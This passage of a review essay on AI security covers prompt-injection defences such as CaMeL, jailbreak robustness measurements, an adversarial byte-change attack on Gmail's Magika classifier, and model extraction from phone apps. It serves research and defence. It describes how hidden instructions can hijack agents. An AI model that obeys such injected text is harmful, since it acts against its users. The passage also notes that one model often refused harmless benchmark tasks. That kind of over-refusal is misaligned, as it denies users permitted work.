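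The most common reply is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack but see little improvement in the worst case. The distinction matters because attackers can try many times. If 1.5% of attacks succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 different messages has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

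Their pessimism about evaluation now seems too strong, though, because Nasr and colleagues showed that a well-funded team can test many defences to a demanding standard. Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers, so they helped to make progress on a problem they had called so difficult.

Prompt injection is also easier to define than a jailbreak, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can check whether an agent sent an email without having to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence can therefore control the agent's actions rather than rely on the model to recognise an attack.

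### A defence by design

The best-known defence of this kind is CaMeL, which Willison describes as a Google DeepMind project. Carlini and Tramèr also helped create it. It appeared in 2025 and builds on an idea Willison proposed two years earlier.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. Someone has hidden an instruction in the notes that tells the agent to email them to an outsider as well. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

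1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools. It never sees the notes.
2. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has another model summarise them, and emails the summary to the colleague.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the notes and records that their contents are untrusted.
4. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
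5. Before sending the email, the software can check a security policy, such as a rule that private information may go only to people with permission to read it.

The second model may follow the hidden instruction, but the worst it can do is return a bad summary. It can't send anything, and the program contains just one email.

The policy check is meant to stop attacks that work within the plan. If the user had asked the agent to email the summary to whoever the notes list as project leader, an attacker could change the name in the notes. The program would run as written but send the summary to the wrong person, unless a policy prevented it.

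In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs restrict each agent to a narrower range of tasks.

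### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tasks agents could still complete under CaMeL. It used 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as listing the sensors that might reveal an overheating compressor, and a language model judged the results. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

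Most of the failures arose because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds that it needs another can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if the planning model anticipated the need. The performance loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning, which fits the smaller loss for the strongest models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched the security policies off, so the loss of 21.6 points came from planning in advance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured what the policies add to the cost. They ran 16 banking tasks three times each and compared CaMeL with an agent of their own, called Randori:

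| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, no exceptions | not tested | 54.2% |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The uncertainty is large (plus or minus 27 points for CaMeL with its policies on) because there were only 16 different tasks, but the number completed fell steeply for both models.

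The policies added little security on this test. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them. Planning in advance had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the other 47, so the policies may add more security in practice than they did here.

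Randori recovers most of the lost tasks in two ways. It tests its program in a simulated environment, where mistakes do no harm, before running it on real accounts. The planning model can also mark specific outside data as trusted in advance, such as the payment details in a file that the user asked it to follow. With these exceptions allowed, only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data comes from can distinguish this attack from a legitimate payment, because the user wanted the payee to come from the file. Without the exception, Randori blocked the attack but could not complete the task.

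### Gaps between secure parts

A guarantee for one agent doesn't necessarily protect a group of agents that work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. When the coordinating agent passed on a summary of the data, the messaging agent treated everything it received as its user's instructions, so an instruction hidden in the database could take control of it.

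To address this, the team sent instructions and data between agents separately and had the software enforce the separation. They tested this method on a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL alone, and none with the new method. In the industrial tasks, the new method lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. The team published a serious weakness in CaMeL even though one member had helped to design it and works for a security company.

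Garby and colleagues found more ordinary flaws in CaMeL's software. For example, it sometimes stopped treating text as untrusted when a program inserted that text into a longer message. They addressed this in their own system with a computer-checked proof that it tracks untrusted text correctly. A defence by design moves the problem from the model's behaviour, which nobody can prove secure, to ordinary software, which engineers know how to inspect and repair. This is progress, although an agent that follows these rules can do less.

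### Are models becoming harder to attack?

The benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues used also shows how different models cope without CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

The fairest comparison across generations is between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its much newer GPT-5.5, which completed more ordinary tasks than GPT-4.1 and resisted every attack. Flash Lite's low figure is less impressive because it completed so few ordinary tasks that it may also have failed at many of the attackers' tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks on this benchmark, which may also have improved its score.

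But these were fixed attacks from a 2024 benchmark, so developers had plenty of time to prepare for them. Results like this score of zero had been reported for most of the 12 defences before Nasr and colleagues examined them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, and note that adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model included.

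Measuring how long an expert needs to break a model avoids part of this problem, because the expert can adapt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, and tested it on questions about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the older system, using a method that was already public, and more than 7 hours on the newer system, which required a new method.

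This fortyfold rise is strong evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. However, it compares only two systems, which may come from different companies, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasted 5 hours of work for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the improvement made attacks harder but not impossible.

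The institute analysed results from a public competition and found that differences in models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them.

A later comparison, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The research organisation tested four leading models under identical conditions and measured the cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A better-funded attacker might still get past those two, but the difference between the models is large. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of protections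 that other developers already use in their products. The companies behind the weaker models could therefore have improved them without new research.

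## How does academic security research reach the people who build and run AI?

Research is most likely to lead to protections when researchers work directly with the engineers who run a system. Public catalogues of attacks and free testing tools reach many more people, but there is little evidence of how often they change what companies do. Some inexpensive, well-known protections have gone unused for years.

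### What practitioners know

In 2020 few organisations knew how to protect the machine learning systems they had built. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 of them. The team, all from Microsoft, spoke at each one to a developer of machine learning models and to someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which contradicts its detailed results.)

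These organisations should have known more than most, since eighteen had over 1,000 employees and ten worked in cybersecurity. Yet many security analysts assumed that popular free toolkits for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted attacks. Others left security to the company that supplied their AI service, much as many British businesses still rely on buying from a large supplier for protection.

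The organisations also worried about different attacks from the ones researchers studied most. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten named poisoning and only two named adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because the organisations remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began posting abuse within a day. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, whose main worries were malware and fraudulent emails, said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". That view was defensible because few such attacks had been recorded.

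Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a separate study from their later survey of 271 people. Of the 139, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. The last figure is probably too high for practitioners in general. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined to answer it because the subject was unfamiliar or seemed irrelevant.

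Some participants had experienced evasion or poisoning, but ordinary security problems such as access control worried them more. People who knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about them. Learning about attacks may make people take them seriously, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about them. Some low concern was informed, since participants who dismissed an attack often explained that the way they used their model made it infeasible. Critics of academic research have asked for this kind of reasoning about access.

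A more recent comparison, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023, and found that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The difference is too small to rely on, since the p-values were 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning, just either side of the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

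The same team also tried teaching the subject through capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a deliberately weak system. Students at Carnegie Mellon University attacked a chatbot by corrupting the data it learned from, and the team concluded that such exercises interest people. Finding out whether those students go on to build safer systems would take a longer study.

These studies provide little evidence about today's teams, many of which build on a language model that somebody else trained. According to a newer figure in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, only 29% of companies say they are fully equipped against AI threats. That figure may understate how prepared companies are, because a sensible manager might hesitate to call any company "fully" equipped.

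### Telling the maker

Research leads to fixes most directly through coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell a product's maker about a flaw and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. This works well for products that run on the maker's own servers, because one fix protects every customer, though EchoLeak and ShadowLeak still took months to fix.

Companies may also offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The money gives people a reason to look, and a programme's rules can specify which tests the company permits. But bounties work better for flaws that engineers can fix permanently than for jailbreaks, which attackers can keep rewording.

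Telling vendors about a security flaw doesn't get it fixed if they don't answer or have no fix. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues found that many phone apps let attackers copy the AI models inside them. They contacted 12 major vendors, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five responded. More disclosure would have helped two of the vendors that did not protect their models, because they had been unaware of the leak or its impact. Another two knew about the impact but had no good solution, which more disclosure would not have given them.

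Kumar and colleagues wanted AI flaws to receive identification numbers and severity scores, as other software flaws do, so that everyone could refer to the same problem and judge its urgency. Flaws in products such as Copilot now receive both, but the scoring is still unsettled. EchoLeak, for example, received two different ratings. A public entry helps most when customers have a patch to install. When a company fixes the flaw on its own servers, the entry is mainly useful to other developers, who can learn what kind of mistake to look for.

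### From attack to fix in Gmail

Researchers who work for a company, or alongside its engineers, can help fix flaws as well as report them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by a team from Google and Google DeepMind, describes a laboratory attack on one weakness in Gmail and a working repair for it.

Gmail checks attachments for malware, but running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so it identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that Google has also published for anyone to use, is one of the programs that identify the type. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another type of file, so that Gmail would send it to the wrong scanner.

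Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Because Gmail was using the same network that Google had published, the researchers could calculate how each of those bytes affected Magika's answer. They changed the most promising byte, checked the result and repeated this until Magika got the file type wrong. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to fool it 90% of the time.

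Many such changes would break the file, and malware that doesn't open is useless, so the researchers looked for places where a change doesn't affect how a file works, such as comments in a PDF. Using only these places, they needed 13 changes to fool Magika 90% of the time across seven common file formats.

Getting malware through Gmail took more than fooling Magika. Gmail refused files whose names ended in ".exe", and it appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decided. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, altered it, and removed the ending from its name. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled, and it still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The 90% figure is therefore the failure rate of Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, the researchers showed that the attack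 can work, but with a file that some recipients would not know how to open.

The researchers then looked for a defence. They assumed that Gmail would keep its network private and that attackers would train substitute networks, find changes that fooled all of them, and hope the same changes would fool Gmail's.

| Change to Gmail's private network | What happened |
|---|---|
| Retrain it from a different random start | Ten changed bytes worked 35% of the time with one substitute, and more often with several |
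| Read different parts of each file | Attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time |
| Train it on altered files | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, or below 90% with stronger training, and larger changes still worked |
| Scramble each file with a secret key | Fifty changed bytes worked 20% of the time against attackers with 512 substitutes |

The last method uses part of AES, a standard form of encryption that mixes data over several rounds. Full encryption would hide the patterns Magika needs to recognise a file, so the researchers applied only one round to each 16-byte block. They trained the network on files scrambled with Gmail's key. An attacker's substitute models, trained with other keys, learn different patterns, so changes that fool them seldom fool Gmail. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

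Google put this defence into Gmail. It helps, but less than it first appears to, because the original attackers had an exact copy of Gmail's network and the later ones did not. Keeping a retrained network private had already made the attack harder. Someone who stole the key, or could send Gmail a very large number of test files, might still get past the new version, and the researchers did not claim to have solved adversarial examples. They wanted Magika to stop being the easiest part of Gmail's defences to beat, which is a more useful goal for an engineer.

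This case was unusually easy because the researchers had permission to test the real system and could work with the team that ran it. Google could also replace the network without asking users to install anything. Few outside academics have these advantages, and an outsider who sent malware through Gmail without permission could lose their account or face legal trouble.

Magika's developers at Google had warned that they had not designed it to withstand attackers, and had invited people to send adversarial examples. Google used it in Gmail anyway because it identified many file types more accurately than older methods. The defence came only after researchers had shown what an attacker could do, which is a good argument for attack research on real products.

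This route also depends on the company's consent. The affected team at Google approved publication, and the researchers released the code for their defence but not for their attack. A company could refuse permission to publish a more embarrassing result, so the published cases probably make cooperation look smoother than it is. Researchers also bring their knowledge to companies when they change jobs. By the time the paper appeared, two of its researchers had moved to OpenAI and Anthropic.

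### Catalogues of attacks

Most organisations have no researchers of their own, so they need somebody to collect and sort the findings. In ordinary cybersecurity, many defenders use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers who discover a new attack on machine learning register it there, so that security staff could see old and new threats in one place.

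MITRE built a separate catalogue for AI, called ATLAS, with updates recorded since June 2021. In autumn 2025 it contained 66 attack techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE (2026) reported in May that the Secure AI project had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Techniques outnumber mitigations in this catalogue too, though one mitigation, such as limiting an agent's permissions, can work against many techniques.

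ATLAS now also grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible" means somebody has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. The grades are a simple answer to the complaint that papers make every attack look equally urgent. A hospital with little time can look first at higher-graded techniques, and a researcher can see which threats lack evidence from outside the laboratory.

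Findings can enter ATLAS without passing through an academic journal. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on agents at Black Hat and other industry conferences. It combined these attacks with other published work in a free catalogue, then worked with MITRE to adapt entries for ATLAS. This route is probably faster than waiting for a systematisation paper. It also gives a company that sells protection against agent attacks some influence over which attacks defenders read about.

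ATT&CK itself has begun to cover AI. The October 2026 version added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Security staff who never open ATLAS will therefore see some of this material, more than six years after Kumar and colleagues asked for a single view of both kinds of threat.

OWASP's list gives teams with no time to study over a hundred techniques ten risks to start with, and advice on each. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, according to the security company ReversingLabs (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of software flaws and of harm caused by AI, and ran automated classifiers on them. About 86% of the 7,714 records (6,639) contained enough detail to sort.

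The experts' votes still counted alongside the incidents. The incident data closely matched practitioners' views on leaks of sensitive information, which ranked second. But misinformation ranked only seventh, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it was among the leading risks by number of incidents. The difference may be partly because a chatbot's false answer often appears in public, whereas a leaked file may stay hidden.

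According to OWASP, people downloaded the new list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. That shows practitioners want this kind of guidance, but downloading a list takes little effort, and some of the readers were probably security vendors. A better measure would be how many developers removed an agent's unnecessary permissions after reading it. The project's sponsors also include companies that sell AI security.

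NIST's taxonomy, the third widely used reference, mainly gives researchers and officials common definitions. NIST says it is not meant to be exhaustive. Cisco argues that all three references leave gaps and offers its own framework, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. In Cisco's comparison, only its own framework receives full marks on all seven criteria.

At least one of Cisco's ratings looks doubtful. In December 2025, Cisco gave ATLAS a "no" for covering multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added agent techniques that autumn. Publishing yet another framework can also cause confusion, because two teams may describe the same attack in different terms. OWASP has responded with a guide that links its advice to other frameworks, which helps, but somebody has to update the links whenever a framework changes.

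### Tools, standards and contracts

A testing tool lets an engineer repeat a published attack without reading the paper. In 2020, free tools such as CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could already test models against altered inputs. Kumar and colleagues wanted them to also cover model stealing and membership inference, and to run automatically whenever a developer changed a product, as many ordinary security tests do.

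Newer tools cover language models. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes garak as a framework with reusable sets of attacks for testing a model's protections. Other tools work while a product is running. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) gives the examples of Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which tries to detect prompt injection as it happens, and Llama Guard 3, which classifies a user's input and the model's response.

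Developers risk relying on a fixed set of attacks. Such sets gave false reassurance about the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Filters have a similar weakness. The paper on development tools cites earlier experiments in which single protections were brittle and combinations of attacks succeeded more often. These tools are still worth using because they catch careless mistakes with little effort and free skilled testers to look for less obvious ones.

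Academic code often isn't good enough to become such a tool. In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined 25 projects for stealing models from phones and similar devices, and 25 for protecting those models. They looked for each project's code and gave two cybersecurity graduate students up to a week to get it working. By a count of the entries in their results, they reproduced 8 of the attacks and 16 of the defences. The reproduced defences included all six that were products maintained by industry, but only 10 of the 19 academic ones.

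Most of the failures happened because the researchers had not released any code. Other projects had missing parts or dead links, or needed old hardware. Researchers can fix the first problem by publishing their code. Fixing the others requires somebody to maintain the software for years after the paper comes out, and academics get little credit for that.

Standards can turn advice into product requirements. OWASP has taken over the Agent Control Standard, which extends OWASP's guidance towards enforcing limits on an agent while it runs. A standard is most powerful when a large customer demands it. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that companies supplying software to US governments already had to let an independent team try to break into it, but that almost nobody was doing the same for machine learning.

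A contract can also specify the wrong thing. If a buyer asks only for proof that the seller tested for prompt injection, the seller could comply by running a fixed set of attacks once. A more useful contract would require limits that the buyer can check, such as a list of everything an agent can read and everywhere it can send data. Small businesses rarely have the power to negotiate such terms, so they depend on larger customers to negotiate them.

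### Models that anyone can copy

AI models in phone apps show how slowly published knowledge can spread. An app that reads text from a photograph or recognises a face may include its own model, which keeps the user's data on the phone and works offline. But anyone who downloads the app also downloads the model. A competitor could copy it, and a criminal could study it to learn how to fool a check that a real person is in front of the camera.

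Researchers have known since at least 2019 that models can be extracted from apps. That year, a team extracted 211 models from a collection of 16,500 apps. Sun and colleagues later searched 46,753 apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning; 59% of those encrypted their models. Nayan and colleagues then collected about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards and found roughly 16,500 models in them. A tool that does little more than unpack an app and look for readable model files could extract 48.81% of those models.

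The figure falls to 33.83% when each model is counted only once, because many apps contain the same model. Some of the models may also be free for anyone to use, and so not need hiding. But the share of models the tool could extract had been rising, despite greater awareness of the problem and more ways to prevent it.

The time and effort needed to encrypt a model don't explain this well. On a Pixel 6 phone, encrypting a one-megabyte model file took 0.05 seconds and decrypting it took 0.02. Samsung and Apple provide encryption for models on their devices.

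Nayan and colleagues suggest that the protections don't fit what developers use. Companies mostly tie their protections to their own products, and the few academic solutions focus on TensorFlow, which accounted for only about 7% of the models. Incentives probably matter too. Sun and colleagues found that many apps license a model from a specialist vendor, so a leak may cost the vendor much more than the app's maker. Apps encrypted their models about 75% of the time when they used software from SenseTime, which sells such models, but only about 25% of the time when they used free frameworks such as TensorFlow.

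Encryption doesn't fully protect a model on a phone, because the phone has to decrypt the model before using it, and an attacker can try to copy it from memory at that moment. Sun and colleagues copied models this way from 18 of the 29 apps they tested. Because apps share models, those 18 leaks affected 347 apps. Some developers also leave the decryption key inside the app.

But when Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models a few years later, they did not get a complete, useful copy of any of them. Some apps resisted inspection, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country to run the model. Encryption therefore stops people from copying thousands of models, even if it cannot stop a determined attacker from stealing one. A developer who rejects it as imperfect gives up a good deal of protection.

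That distinction can be lost when one paper summarises another. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) concludes that encryption and code obfuscation, which makes software hard to read, are insufficient against a newer tool that automates the reuse of stolen models. That may be true of a skilled attack on a particular app. But the review also says that Nayan and colleagues extracted 16,500 models. They found that many, but their tool could extract roughly 8,000 of them.

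Stronger protections are harder to use. A developer can run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that other programs cannot read, but these environments are small and slow. One academic system, ShadowNet, puts only the sensitive parts of a model there. Nayan and colleagues made it work with the models from the original paper, but they first had to choose how to disguise each model, split it by hand and write two new programs to run it. They could not test it on the models they collected from real apps.

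*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existing defences as partial and says they significantly reduce speed and convenience. It also finds that many attacks on mobile AI models rely on strong assumptions. So researchers have not given app developers a practical defence against a skilled model thief or a clear idea of how likely they are to face one.

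It is less clear how much companies keep secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* suggests that companies may hide their protections, citing a remark by Nayan and colleagues that they were "not aware of industry defense solutions". Zhang applies the remark to several kinds of model theft, but Nayan and colleagues were describing only one, in which an attacker infers a model's contents from indirect clues such as power use or timing. For the simple theft of model files, they found that most defences came from industry and were publicly documented. Companies may keep other defences secret, but secrecy cannot explain why so many apps ship with a readable model.

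### What comes back to researchers

Researchers also need information from companies, because lab experiments can't show which attacks people use in practice. The evidence they get comes in several forms, each with gaps.

Anonymous surveys can uncover incidents that never reached the news. Grosse and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first published estimate of such incidents for machine learning. Anonymity made it easier for people to answer, but it prevented anyone from examining the affected systems to confirm what had happened. One person still refused to take part, citing confidentiality.

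Public databases offer more detail and cover thousands of cases, but they record few prompt injections. By contrast, Microsoft's Security Response Center, cited in the paper on development tools, considers indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Microsoft can see attacks on its own products that the public can't. But the centre also receives reports from researchers looking for flaws, so its view may partly reflect what researchers like to test.

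A company can share patterns of misuse without naming anyone. Anthropic has published an analysis of accounts that misused its models, covering the period up to March 2026. Its staff and automated systems identified the accounts and summarised what each had done. Anthropic then matched the actions in those summaries to entries in ATT&CK and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. It counted 13,873 actions involving 482 techniques.

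Critics of academic research want more of this kind of threat analysis. A researcher could use it to choose which techniques to test, and a defender could compare the list with existing protections. The analysis covers only the people Anthropic caught, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. It also describes attacks carried out with AI, so a company that deploys an email agent would learn more from similar data on attempts to hijack agents, including failed ones.

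Companies have understandable reasons not to publish such data. A full account of a prompt injection could reveal a customer's private messages or teach others to repeat the attack. It could also help someone sue. If a company reports that its agent leaked a client's files because the agent had unnecessary permissions, the client's lawyer has most of what they need to sue. A company may be safer in court if it investigates less and writes less down, but then others can't learn from its mistake.

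The law can discourage researchers as well. Testing a live product may break its terms of use, and outsiders often can't tell in advance whether the company will thank them or threaten to sue. People with permission, like the Gmail team, can examine the real system, but cautious outsiders fall back on models they can download, which may help explain why so many papers study models in isolation. Strauss and colleagues have proposed legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who test in good faith, which would address both problems.

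Some companies have used confidential access as a compromise for other software. Kumar and colleagues suggested centres for machine learning modelled on the "transparency centres" of Kaspersky and Huawei, secure sites where visitors can inspect a product's code but the company keeps control of it. Inspectors could check a defence that a company doesn't want attackers to study, such as Gmail's scrambling. But if they can't publish what they find, the company's customers may be better protected while other developers keep making the same mistakes.
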